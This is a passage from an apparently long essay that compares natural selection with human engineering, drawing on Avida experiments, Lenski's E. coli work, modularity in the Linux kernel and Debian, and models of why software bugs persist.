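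The limits so far concern how much information a genome can gain and keep, but they don't guarantee that selection will find anything intricate. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, explain that selection can search an enormous number of possibilities efficiently if a series of variants, each fitter than the last, leads to the result. Without such a path, a structure that needs many parts at once is extremely unlikely to appear.

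Whether a path exists depends on how the parts interact. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* describes two extremes in a mathematical model of a genome with five million bases. If each base affects fitness independently, improvements continue until the genome is the best possible, and about three-quarters of a random starting sequence changes along the way. If the effect of every base depends on all the others, evolution stops after about 17 improvements because any further single change would lower fitness, even though far better genomes exist. Real genomes lie between these extremes.

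Gene duplication opens some of the paths. A copying error occasionally produces a second copy of a gene. One copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes, so the organism can acquire a new function without losing the one it depends on. The human genes for the red- and green-sensitive pigments arose this way from a single gene. Evolution also puts old parts to new uses. Some Antarctic fish have an antifreeze protein whose gene evolved from the gene for a digestive enzyme.

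Biologists have watched both processes in the laboratory. Richard Lenski started 12 flasks of *E. coli* in 1988. His group freezes a sample from each one every 500 generations so that it can revive the ancestors and compare them with their descendants, as National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old* describes. In 2003 the bacteria in one flask turned out to be feeding on citrate, a chemical in the broth that *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. They already had a gene for taking up citrate, but it was switched off in oxygen. A duplication had put a second copy of the gene next to a switch that was on in oxygen.

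That duplication wasn't enough by itself. When Lenski's group restarted the experiment from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from the later ones. *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) explains that the new ability depended on earlier genetic changes in the population, not on several lucky mutations arising at once.

### Evolving a logic function

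The most complete record of a complex feature evolving comes from software. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues followed every step in Avida, the world of self-copying programs mentioned earlier. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying introduced random errors, and each new program replaced an existing one, so faster copiers took over.

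A program could speed up by performing any of nine logic functions on two 32-bit strings. The simplest doubled the program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a one wherever the two strings agree and a zero wherever they differ. The only logic operation among the available instructions was NAND, which outputs a zero only when both inputs are one. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus other instructions to move the intermediate results around. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

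They ran populations for the equivalent of nearly 16,000 generations under different rewards:

| Functions that earned extra speed | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more variants, an average of about 21 million each, compared with 12 million for populations with all nine rewards. Those in the middle row did nearly as well as the first group, and EQU evolved in at least one of them whichever simpler functions went unrewarded. So EQU needed useful intermediate steps, but not any particular one.

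In one population that the researchers examined closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, and all but one of the new ones were in place before any program performed EQU. The 35 therefore did not all arrive together, though the finished program alone might suggest that they did.

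Eighteen of the 111 steps were harmful. Step 110 broke a simpler function and more than halved the program's fitness, and step 111 produced EQU. When the researchers reversed step 110, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful step immediately before it.

Barton and Zuidema caution that such detours are much harder in nature. A mutation that reduces fitness by a fraction s survives for about 1/s generations, and the second mutation has to arise in that time. For two particular sites with mutation rates μ₁ and μ₂, the pair therefore arises at a rate of roughly μ₁μ₂/s. In Avida each site mutates once in 400 copies, so if the first mutation halves fitness, the rate is about one in 80,000. At a human mutation rate of about one in 100 million per site, it is one in 5 quadrillion.

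An obvious objection is that the researchers biased the experiment by rewarding the simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on simpler ones that are useful too. This is a fair answer for a test of the theory, but we can't learn from the experiment how often such a series of steps occurs in nature. The need for these steps also means that a search for an intelligent system would depend a good deal on the choice of rewards, as Thompson's search did.

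### Does selection favour complexity?

In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram suspects that natural selection makes organisms more like engineered systems, whereas most writers who contrast evolution with engineering assume that selection makes organisms so complicated. He argues that selection can improve a feature only if small changes to the underlying program have fairly predictable effects on behaviour. Complex behaviour rarely meets this condition, so whatever selection optimises must be quite simple. He thinks this is a large part of why bodies consist of separate organs, each with some simple properties that selection can adjust.

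Part of Wolfram's evidence is his own experience of trying hard to build search procedures that would improve programs step by step until they showed a particular complex behaviour. They never worked, and he always went back to trying every program or picking them at random. The populations that earned speed only for EQU failed in much the same way, but 23 others succeeded when partial results also earned credit. His failures may therefore be due as much to his scoring as to complexity. He also uses "complexity" to mean behaviour that is hard to predict from the program, whereas a kidney has many parts but its behaviour is easy to predict.

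The most complex organisms have become more complex over time, but this could happen whether or not lineages generally tend to become more complex. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and complexity*, calls such a tendency a driven trend and distinguishes it from a passive one, in which lineages are as likely to become simpler as more complex. Because life began with simple organisms, and nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live, even undirected change would raise the maximum complexity. Miconi judges that the trend is passive. Darwin asked what an earthworm would gain from being highly organised.

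Some complexity may have built up without selection for it. In 1999 the molecular biologist Arlin Stoltzfus set out a mechanism now known as constructive neutral evolution, which *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* explains step by step. Suppose molecule A does its job alone and molecule B happens to stick to it. A mutation then damages A, but B holds A in shape, so the mutation does no harm and can spread by chance. Now A can't work without B. Later mutations are more likely to deepen this dependence than to restore A exactly. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* describes the outcome as an organism with one more necessary part and no increase in fitness.

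The best case is the spliceosome, a machine of more than 100 proteins and several RNA molecules in human cells. It removes introns, stretches of RNA that must come out before the cell can use a gene's message. The ancestors of these introns cut themselves out. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* cites evidence that some of the spliceosome's proteins now compensate for decayed RNA structures. It also concedes that another of Stoltzfus's examples, the scrambled genes that some single-celled organisms reassemble before use, rests more on logic than on data.

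Lynch connects this kind of complexity with the drift barrier. In a small population, selection can't reliably remove additions that are only slightly harmful, so spare DNA, introns and duplicate genes accumulate. Consistent with this, *E. coli*, which has huge populations, has very little of the spare DNA that fills most of the human genome. Lynch and Allan Force also explained how two copies of a gene can both become necessary without either improving. Each copy loses a different part of the original gene's function, so the organism then needs both.

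If Stoltzfus and Lynch are even partly right, counting an organism's parts overstates what an engineer would have to match. Someone who wanted what the spliceosome does might manage with much less machinery. (They could also leave out the introns.)

### Selection compared with a designer

Selection's great advantage is that it works without a theory of which properties of a part matter, whereas a designer has to know or guess. Selection acts on the whole organism in its actual surroundings, so every property that affects survival counts, including those a designer would not have thought of. Thompson's circuit shows the same advantage in hardware, because it depended on cells that had no apparent connection to the output.

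Natural selection doesn't always produce more compact designs than human engineers do, though. The evolved programs for EQU needed a median of 28 instructions, compared with 19 in the hand-written version. Avida gave longer programs proportionally more running time, so there was little selection for shorter ones. Extra DNA is a greater disadvantage in bacteria, and their genomes are compact.

Natural selection can't plan. An engineer can make a machine worse for a month because next month's change will make it better. A lineage can do this only by luck, as in the Avida program that broke a working function one step before it gained EQU. Selection also can't throw away a bad layout and start again, because every intermediate form has to live and reproduce. In mammals, the nerve that controls most of the voice box leaves the brain, runs down into the chest, loops around a large artery near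 the heart and runs back up the neck. The route was short in fish-like ancestors, which had no neck, but in a giraffe the detour is several metres long. An engineer could reroute the nerve, but selection would need a series of embryos, each able to survive, that led from the old route to the new one.

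## How large software is organised, and how a cell differs

An engineer can safely reroute a part only if they know what else depends on it, and nobody knows that for the whole of a large software system. The Linux kernel had 259,939 functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) in January 2026, according to Shape of Code's *Number of calls to/from functions vs function length* (2026). Someone who studied one function a minute for eight hours every day would need about a year and a half to get through them, and other programmers would have rewritten many of them by then. The kernel had 15 million lines, about a third of its present size, when CodeScene's *Software (r)Evolution (Part 4)* examined it, and few people could have kept even that much in their heads.

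### Modules, interfaces and layers

Teams manage large programs by dividing them into modules. A module is a part with many internal connections and few external ones, so people can change it largely on its own. Its interface is the set of requests that other code may make of it and the results its developers promise.

When someone saves a document, for example, the word processor calls the kernel to write bytes to a file. A file-system module determines where on the disk the bytes will go, and a driver translates this into commands for that make of disk. The word processor's author needs to know only the kernel's interface for writing files, and the computer's owner can install a different disk without changing the word processor. Modules arranged this way form layers, each of which uses the one below.

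The saving in thought is large. Among 1,000 functions there are 499,500 pairs that might affect each other. If the team splits them into 20 modules of 50, there are 1,225 pairs inside each module and 190 pairs of modules, or 24,690 in all. A programmer who works on one module has to worry about 1,225 pairs and 19 neighbours. (Real modules are leakier than this. One that uses up all the memory will harm the others, whatever its interface promises.)

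Programmers also save work by reusing code. To copy a block of memory, for example, they call an existing function. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Network of networks in Linux operating system*, found that the number of calls a Linux function makes follows an exponential distribution, in which very large values hardly ever occur. The number of calls it receives follows a power law, in which a few functions have enormous numbers of callers. This makes sense because someone has to write every call a function makes, but its author does no extra work when another function calls it.

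### Two watchmakers

The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic argument for modules in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962). In Simon's example, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with 1,000 parts each. Their phones ring often, and whenever one of them answers, the piece he is working on falls apart. Tempus puts each watch together in one go, so he can lose nearly a whole watch when he is interrupted. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten larger units, so he never loses more than a few parts' work.

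Suppose that the phone rings during one step in 100, so each step succeeds with probability q = 0.99. Let E_n be the expected number of steps needed to place n parts without an interruption. The watchmaker must first place n − 1 parts and then take one more step, and with probability 1 − q he has to start again:

E_n = E_(n−1) + 1 + (1 − q)E_n

Starting from E_0 = 0, this works out as

E_n = (q^(−n) − 1) ÷ (1 − q)

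Tempus, who builds the watch as a single assembly of 1,000 parts, needs about 2.32 million steps on average. Hora completes 111 assemblies of ten parts each (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch). Each takes an average of 10.57 steps, for a total of about 1,174, so Tempus is about 2,000 times slower. At ten seconds a step, Hora finishes a watch in a little over three hours, while Tempus needs almost nine months of continuous work.

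Simon's own figure was about 4,000. He multiplied the number of attempts by the work lost in an average interrupted attempt, which he took to be 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora. But nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts, so counting five parts for every attempt makes Hora look about twice as fast as he is.

Using subassemblies matters much more than their exact size. If Hora built ten units of 100 parts and then joined them, he would need about 1,743 steps and would still be over 1,300 times faster than Tempus.

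Simon meant the parable to apply to evolution too, and argued that complex forms evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms. The Avida experiments support him, since EQU never evolved in populations that were not rewarded for simpler functions. But Hora's subassemblies only have to hold together on the bench, whereas an intermediate organism has to live and reproduce. The parable also makes engineering look easier than it is, because Hora already knows where to divide the watch. Much of the work in writing a new program is finding good boundaries between its parts.

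### A bacterium and a kernel

Cells also have modules, and Yan, Fang and colleagues compared those of the bacterium *E. coli* with those of Linux in *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (2010). Some *E. coli* genes make proteins that attach to DNA near other genes and switch them on or off, so the researchers drew a network with a link from each controlling gene to the genes it controls. For Linux they used the call graph, which links each function to every function it calls. According to *Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't* (2010), Mark Gerstein, one of the researchers, wanted to test the common comparison of a genome to an operating system.

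*Linux Versus E. coli* (Zimmer, 2010) describes how researchers compared the bacterium's gene network, drawn from fifty years of experiments, with the Linux kernel's network of 12,391 functions. They sorted genes and functions into three levels by the same rule. A master regulator controls others but has no controller, a middle manager has a controller and also controls others, and a workhorse controls nothing. The researchers then traced everything downstream of each master regulator and called it a module.

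For the history of the networks, they checked which functions had persisted through 24 versions of Linux and which genes persisted across 200 distinct bacteria. Both networks turned out to be hierarchies, but of opposite shapes:

| | *E. coli* gene control | Linux call graph |
|---|---|---|
| Master regulators and middle managers | Under 5% of genes | Over 80% of functions |
| Controllers of a typical workhorse | One or a few | Many |
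| Modules that overlap | 5% | About 80% |
| Most persistent parts | Workhorses | Mostly master regulators and middle managers |
| Most connected parts | Selection tightly constrains them | Programmers keep changing them |

*Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* attributes these differences to the cell's need for robustness and to the effort programmers save by reusing code. A mutation in a part that many modules share could disable much of the cell at once, so selection favours bacteria whose modules are separate. Programmers are short of time, so they build new modules on old ones that they already rely on.

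Programmers can change a function that many others call because they can edit all its callers at the same time and test the result before anyone relies on it. A mutation in a gene that many others depend on comes without matching changes elsewhere, and it affects the bacterium immediately.

The evidence on rates of change is less consistent than it appears in the table. Zimmer reports that *E. coli*'s higher-ranking genes have changed more than its workhorses, yet the best-connected genes also rank high in the hierarchy. Both findings can be right only if the best-connected genes change less than other regulators.

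Other work suggests that the most heavily used code in software can be stable too. In a master's thesis on the Linux kernel's network functions, Miyakawa found a core that every component used and that did not change as development continued. Little Leaps' informal analysis, *Does evolution conserve software code in a similar way to genes?*, found that about 60 per cent of the most conserved functions were general-purpose utilities, similar to the share of housekeeping genes (those active in all cells) among the most conserved human genes. Programmers can rewrite a function's contents without changing its place in the network, so some of the disagreement may arise because authors counted different things as change.

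Russ, who forwarded a summary of the Yale study to a mailing list on complexity, doubted both the comparison and its conclusions. He suspected that low-level parts in biology also improve after larger systems have taken them in, and that biology is just messier because "no one refactors" it. (To refactor code is to reorganise it without changing what it does.)

### What reuse saves and what it spreads

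Suppose that 100 programs need a routine for converting dates, and that anyone who writes one has a one-in-ten chance of making a serious mistake. If each team writes its own, about ten programs will be faulty, and there is practically no chance that all 100 will be. If everyone shares one routine, which takes a hundredth of the work, there is a nine-in-ten chance that no program is faulty and a one-in-ten chance that all 100 are. The average is ten faulty programs either way.

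Left-pad is an 11-line routine that adds characters to the start of a piece of text. In March 2016 a programmer removed it from the public registry where other projects downloaded it, and thousands of projects could not be built until the registry's operators restored it.

Sharing also makes repairs easier. The users of all 100 programs test the same routine, and one correction fixes every copy, so a popular function can become more reliable than code with a single caller (although some bugs in Linux survive for years). Zimmer blames overlapping modules for Linux's bugs and crashes. That is a plausible reading of the two networks, but Yan and colleagues compared their wiring, and crash counts would be better evidence.

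Cells reuse some parts very heavily, but the gene-control network doesn't show this. Ribosomes make every protein in *E. coli* by reading a gene's message and joining amino acids together, and a mutation that wrecks the ribosome kills the cell. The network records only which genes switch others on or off, so the ribosome's genes appear in it as workhorses with a few controllers, even though all of the bacterium's roughly 4,300 protein-coding genes depend on the ribosome.

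### Genes and packages with the same statistics

Pang and Maslov (2013), in *Universal distribution of component frequencies in biological and technological systems*, studied this kind of dependence. They counted how many of some 500 bacterial genomes contained each of about 45,000 families of related genes. They also counted how many of over two million computers had each of about 200,000 Linux packages (bundles of software installed as a unit).

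In both cases a few components were present almost everywhere, and most were rare. If f is the fraction of genomes or computers that contain a component, the number of components with a given f falls off roughly as

P(f) ∝ f^(−γ)

with γ = 1.62 for genes and 1.42 for packages. There is also a bump near f = 1, made up of components that almost no system lacks.

Pang and Maslov attribute this pattern to dependencies between components. If a browser needs a graphics package, and the graphics package needs a compression package, anyone who installs the browser ends up with all three. A component's frequency should therefore rise with the number of others that depend on it, directly or indirectly. They found this correlation in both software packages (0.47) and metabolic enzymes (0.30), the proteins that carry out a cell's chemistry.

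The link is weaker for enzymes partly because a cell often has more than one enzyme that can make a given chemical. When Pang and Maslov traced dependencies between the chemicals instead, the correlation rose to 0.45. A Linux package usually comes with an exact list of what it requires. A cell's requirements are looser, so it can sometimes lose an enzyme and use another.

They also built a simple model in which a network starts from a few seed components and each new component depends on D existing ones picked at random. In this model, the exponent is 1 + 1/D and the core has about N^((D−1)/D) nearly universal components, where N is the total number connected to the core. The measured D was 1.7 for enzymes and 2.4 for packages. At D = 2, the exponent is 1.5, between the two measured exponents, and the core has √N components. If all 45,000 gene families were connected to the core, it would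 contain about 212, not far below the published estimates of 250 to 400 for bacteria.

Chemistry explains why D would be near two for enzymes, since most of them act on two substances. Pang and Maslov say they have no ready explanation for packages, only a vague idea that the easiest way to make a new one is to combine two old ones.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Researchers Find Surprising Similarities Between Genetic and Computer Codes* presents the result as a sign that survival of the fittest applies to technology. The model doesn't support that, because nothing in it dies or competes. It produces the same curve just by attaching new parts to old ones at random. Both evolution and a designer who builds on existing parts would produce this curve, so we can't use it to determine which one did.

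The study also offers a way to compare complexity, by counting layers of dependency. The enzyme network had 34 layers (another estimate goes up to 60) and the package network had over 40, so neither is clearly deeper.

### Fourteen releases of Debian

Debian is an operating system made from the Linux kernel and thousands of packages, and its old releases are public. In *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network*, Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela (2020) reconstructed the dependencies between packages in 14 releases, from the first, which had 486 packages, to the one current in June 2019. They compared these dependency networks with gene-control networks from four bacteria and yeast.

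The modularity index is the share of links that fall inside modules minus the share expected if the links were scattered at random. The software's index rose from 0.5 to about 0.7 from the eighth release onwards. The gene networks scored between 0.55 and 0.8.

By this measure Debian is about as modular as a bacterium. This seems to contradict Yan and colleagues, but the two studies measured modularity differently. Yan and colleagues counted two modules as overlapping if both used the same function, so any widely shared routine made the kernel look less modular. Villegas and colleagues looked for groups of densely interlinked packages, which are far larger units than the functions inside a kernel.

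Reuse increased as Debian grew. In the earliest releases, nothing else depended on about 80 per cent of packages, and this share fell steadily as later packages made use of them. Villegas and colleagues tested how far damage spreads by deleting a random package, then everything that needed it, and so on, 10,000 times for each release. The average fraction of packages lost fell overall across releases, even though more reuse would be expected to spread damage more easily. They suggest that most reuse happens inside modules, so the damage stays there.

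That is encouraging for engineers, with some reservations. Debian grew exponentially, so a smaller fraction can still mean more packages. Very large cascades also became more common relative to small ones. And an ordinary bug rarely disables a package completely, so the test is closer to the left-pad incident than to everyday faults.

Debian differs most clearly from a cell in the middle of the hierarchy. Many Debian packages both depend on others and have others depending on them. In gene-control networks, few genes both control other genes and are controlled by them, and over 85 per cent control no other gene. Villegas and colleagues suggest that genomes grew by adding genes that partly duplicate old ones, so that when one fails another may take over its function, whereas Debian's developers reused existing packages.

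They also liken the manuals and installation files in Debian's packages to non-coding DNA, because both take up a growing share of space in larger systems. The comparison seems strained, because developers add installation files for a purpose, whereas much non-coding DNA may remain only because selection was too weak to remove it.

### Does large software evolve?

Yan and colleagues treat Linux as the work of designers. Linus Torvalds, who started it, gives designers less credit. He warns people never to think they can design something better than what comes from "ruthless massively parallel trial-and-error with a feedback cycle" (quoted on Willison's blog, 2007).

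Linux's history fits that description quite well. Thousands of people propose changes, reviewers reject many of the proposals, and users find faults in the rest. Israeli and Feitelson's *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* examined 810 versions released over 14 years, more than one a week.

In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?* (Communications of the ACM), the computer scientist Edward Lee replies to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used software as his standard example of top-down intelligent design. Dennett pointed in particular to the program that controls a lift, where an engineer has foreseen every contingency. Lee agrees that simple programs are designed this way but denies that Wikipedia, banking systems or phone software were. These came from decades of revision, with many failures along the way.

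Lee uses "evolution" in Darwin's sense, to describe change in populations of programs rather than the gradual growth of one program. Programmers combine and modify existing modules, so programs can in a sense interbreed. Programs that people find useful earn money, which pays for more programs like them. Programming languages and tools survive or die out in the same way, and they shape what the next generation of programmers thinks of writing, so programs and programmers evolve together. Lee borrows an example in which the sea could be said to design the fishing boats of Brittany, because every boat is a copy of another and badly made ones sink before anyone can copy them.

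Each change to software is still made by someone with a purpose, rather than at random, just as a boatbuilder might copy a hull but raise the bow to keep out the spray. Lee concedes that software is written for a purpose, and calls the process a mixture of evolution and design.

Linux passed one million recorded changes in 2020. If programmers threw away ten drafts for every change they kept, they had tried roughly 11 million variants by then to build the entire kernel. An average Avida population tried 12 million programs, and fewer than half the populations evolved a function that the researchers could write in 19 instructions.

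The limit on how much information selection can add gives a similar answer. Keeping one draft in 11 adds at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, so a million such choices add at most 0.43 MB. The kernel's compressed source is 157 MB. Even if only a tenth of that affects what Linux does, selection accounts for less than 3 per cent of that tenth. This understates the value of testing, because programmers often learn from a failed test what went wrong. But most of the content must have come from what the programmers already knew. Lee could fairly answer that they learned much of it from earlier programs, which had also been through trial and error.

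## Why bugs persist in large software

Programmers rely on trial and error most when they hunt for bugs. They run a program until it fails, trace the failure to a mistake and correct it. Thousands of people have been doing this to Linux for more than thirty years, and they still find bugs that are two decades old. According to Premise 2, this persistence is a sign that hand-design is near its limit, but whether that is right depends on why the bugs persist.

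### Too many combinations to test

Modules reduce the number of pairs of parts that might affect each other, but many bugs involve more than a pair and appear only under a certain combination of settings, inputs and timing. Someone who builds the Linux kernel chooses among thousands of configuration options, according to *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 papers and tools on kernel bugs. Thirty on/off options alone allow over a billion different kernels.

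Running tasks at the same time multiplies the possibilities again. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such tasks in over 5 trillion. A race condition is a bug that causes a failure only in some of these orders. For example, two cash machines might both read a balance of £100 from the same account, both pay out £60 and both record a new balance of £40. The error doesn't occur if one machine finishes before the other starts, so a tester can run the same test all day without seeing it.

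Bai and colleagues also analysed 6,946 fixed bugs reported by syzbot, a Google system that continuously tests the kernel by sending it automatically generated requests. Of the bugs that depended on timing, 45 per cent had no test program that reliably triggered the failure, compared with 22 per cent of the rest.

Even a small function with no timing problems can have too many inputs to test exhaustively. If it takes two 32-bit numbers, there are 2^64 possible pairs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need 585 years to try them all. Most software also stores data between requests, so a failure may need a particular sequence of requests and then show up far from its cause. About one in ten of the syzbot fixes changed code in a different directory from the one where the kernel crashed. Those bugs took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33 for the others.

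### Rules that nobody wrote down

A test is useful only if someone knows what the right result is. In the kernel, much of that knowledge is in conventions that experienced developers follow. For example, the kernel counts how many tasks are using each shared object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. Every piece of code that adds one to the count must later subtract one. Bai and colleagues point out that no test suite contains such rules, so a change can pass every test and still break a rule.

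Better specifications would reduce bugs but not eliminate them. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (Hopkins and Hatton, 2019) examines a library of numerical Fortran routines sold by the Numerical Algorithms Group. Mathematical notation defines what each routine should compute, which is about as clear as a specification gets. Even so, over some 30 years of heavy use, people found 4.9 defects per thousand executable lines.

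### Repairs and new code

In August 2006, a programmer fixed a deadlock (a fault in which tasks wait for each other forever) in the kernel code that tracks network connections. His fix removed a line that subtracted one from a usage count, so the kernel sometimes counted an object twice and never freed it. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) traces this bug to its repair in August 2025, 19 years later. Triggering the bug required running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

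At least 4.1 per cent of the syzbot fixes repaired another fix in the same collection. The true share must be higher, because this figure counts only repairs to fixes that syzbot's reports prompted.

Repairs become riskier in proportion to their benefit as a program improves. Challet and Le Du, in *Microscopic Model of Software Bug Dynamics*, simulated a program made of parts, each containing a number of pieces that either work or don't. In a typical run, a programmer who revised a part repaired each faulty piece with probability 0.9 and broke each working piece with probability 0.1. Take a part with 20 pieces. If ten are faulty, the expected number of faulty pieces after a revision is

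0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 2

If only one is faulty, it is

0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2

The same programmer, working with the same care, removes eight bugs in the first case and adds one in the second. Each revision still has a 0.9^20, or 12 per cent, chance of leaving the part free of bugs. A maintainer improves these odds by rejecting changes that seem to make things worse.

In the full simulation, the number of bugs fell quickly at first and then slowly, because the remaining few were hard to find. Adding users or programmers helped less and less. Challet and Le Du chose the error rates for illustration. A programmer who broke a tenth of everything they touched would be very careless, but any error rate above zero has some effect of this kind.

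Meanwhile, the program keeps changing. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) notes that only 30 per cent of the code in kernel version 2.6.33 was more than five years old. People looking for bugs therefore spend much of their time on code that did not exist during earlier searches.

Old code improves if people leave it alone. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) describes Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. Over 7.5 years and 15 releases, reports of security flaws in the original code became less frequent, although the median flaw lasted at least 2.6 years and new code kept adding more flaws.

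### How much testing can guarantee

Suppose that a bug causes failures at an average rate of r per hour and that programmers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−rt). A bug that survives adds r to the program's failure rate, so its expected contribution after testing is

r e^(−rt)

A frequent bug contributes little, because testers have almost certainly found it. A very rare bug also contributes little, because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst bug is in between. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

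e^(−rt)(1 − rt) = 0, so r = 1/t

At that rate the contribution is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No bug can contribute more than this, so a program that started with N bugs has an expected failure rate of at most

N/(et)

Bishop and Bloomfield derived this bound in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996) and remarked that it was surprising. It predicts reliability far into the future without any record of past failures, and the only thing one has to estimate about the program is how many bugs it started with.

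Take a program with 1,000 bugs and a million hours of testing, which is 114 years on one machine or six weeks on 1,000 machines. The failure rate is then at most

1,000 ÷ (2.718 × 1,000,000) ≈ 0.00037 per hour

This guarantees a mean time to failure, the average running time before something goes wrong, of about 2,700 hours, or 16 weeks.

In the worst case, every bug causes a failure once in a million hours. The program starts with a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours. Testing it for 114 machine-years removes 632 of the bugs and leaves 368, which makes the program less than three times as reliable.

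Real bugs vary much more in how often they appear, which raises the mean time to failure. If the 1,000 rates were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the mean time to failure would be about 4.2 times the guaranteed minimum, or 11,500 hours. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the bound to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they later derived a tighter bound for failure rates whose logarithms follow a bell curve. Failure rates plausibly follow roughly this distribution because a program reaches a given line only after a series of branches, whose probabilities multiply.

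With either refinement, doubling the guaranteed time between failures still takes twice as much testing. Engineers set targets such as one failure per billion hours for the most critical functions of an airliner. For a program that started with 1,000 bugs, guaranteeing that rate would require about 370 billion hours of testing, or 42 million years on one machine.

The bound also depends on some generous assumptions. Programmers have to fix each bug at its first failure without creating another, and the testing has to resemble real use. Bishop and Bloomfield worked out what happens otherwise:

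- A faulty fix creates a new bug, which has faced no testing yet. Its contribution also shrinks with time, so one bad fix makes little difference in the long run.
- If a bug has to cause d failures before anyone can diagnose it, the bound rises to Nd/(et). With ten failures per bug, the 2,700 hours become 270.
- If people start to use a part of the program that testers ignored, the clock for that part starts at zero.

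They checked the bound on three programs from an earlier experiment, which contained 31 distinct faults between them. Under random tests, most of the times to failure were longer than the bound. This was a fairly easy test because they already knew the number of faults. For a new program, they would have had to guess it, for instance from the number of lines.

### Bugs that appear once in 5,000 years

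In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published the classic measurements of how often individual bugs cause failures. He examined records of bugs in IBM's mainframe software and found that about a third of the bugs each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of running time. IBM knew about these bugs because it had so many customers. Across 5,000 machines, such a bug appears about once a year.

For a customer with one machine, a fix for such a bug prevents only 0.0002 failures a year, which isn't worth the risk of introducing a new bug. If one fix in a hundred introduced a bug that appeared once a year, the average fix would cause 0.01 failures a year, 50 times as many as it prevented.

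Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, try to explain why the failure rate of a large system in these records falls slowly, roughly as k/t for some constant k, even though the chance that any single bug survives testing falls exponentially. They argue that a large program has bugs of every degree of rarity. After t hours, testers have removed nearly all the bugs that cause failures at rates well above 1/t, while those with rates well below 1/t seldom cause failures. Most failures therefore come from bugs with rates near 1/t, and as testing removes these, rarer bugs cause most of the failures that remain.

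Each tenfold increase in testing therefore removes about the same number of bugs. If 1,000 bugs are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude of failure rate, the first tenfold increase removes about 200, and so does the next, which takes ten times as long. Brady and colleagues found that Adams's data fitted this pattern well for the rarer bugs, but that the number of more frequent bugs fell more steeply as the failure rate rose.

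Their model also explains why a program that has passed its tests often fails as soon as someone else tries it. The first testers have removed only the bugs that their own tests triggered. Debugging removes the smallest number of bugs that will let the program pass, which Brady and colleagues call a version of Murphy's law. In the model, code that runs rarely is also no safer than the rest. It has fewer chances to fail, but testers have had fewer chances to find its bugs, and these two effects cancel.

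### The same equation for genes

Brady and colleagues apply almost the same mathematics to harmful mutations in a species. Let p be the share of individuals with a certain defect, E the chance that it stops its carrier from reproducing, and μ the rate at which mutation creates it. In each generation

change in p = μ − Ep

The share of a population that carries a defect, p, stops changing when p = μ/E, where μ is the rate at which mutation introduces the defect and E is the fraction of carriers it prevents from reproducing. If two defects arise at the same rate, one that prevents reproduction in one carrier out of a thousand will be a thousand times as common as one that prevents it in every carrier. Selection and software testing are both poor at removing mild defects.

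They stress that the consequences differ, though. A species benefits when selection removes as few individuals as possible, because fewer die early and more genetic variety remains for the next change in the environment. Leftover bugs give a program no such benefit, and a change in how people use it may trigger them. The model also omits helpful mutations, so it covers how selection removes defects but not how it builds anything new.

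The simple bound leaves out the bugs that programmers keep adding, which are the software counterpart of the mutation term. Suppose programmers add 50 bugs a month and fix each one the first time it causes a failure. The number of bugs will then settle at a level where users find a total of 50 a month, however long the project goes on. With a million users, each would find a new bug about once in 20,000 months. Users of a popular program can therefore report bugs steadily even though it hardly ever fails for any one of them.

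### How long bugs last in Linux

Bugs in Linux typically last for months or years, but the studies differ in what they time:

| Study | Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palix and colleagues | First version with the fault | First version without it | 2.5–3.0 years | 1.5–2.2 years |
| Qu | Change that introduced the bug | Fix | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Bai and colleagues | First crash that syzbot recorded | Fix | 138 days | 35 days |

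Palix and colleagues wrote programs that scan source code for a dozen kinds of fault, such as using memory after freeing it. They scanned every 2.6 version of the Linux kernel, released between December 2003 and May 2011, and followed each fault from version to version. Programmers introduced such faults at a rising rate, but the rate at which they removed them rose slightly faster. Faults likely to have a visible effect disappeared soonest, some kinds after an average of only a year.

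This method finds faults whether or not anyone has noticed them, but only those with a recognisable pattern. It would miss a routine that computes the wrong thing but contains no such pattern.

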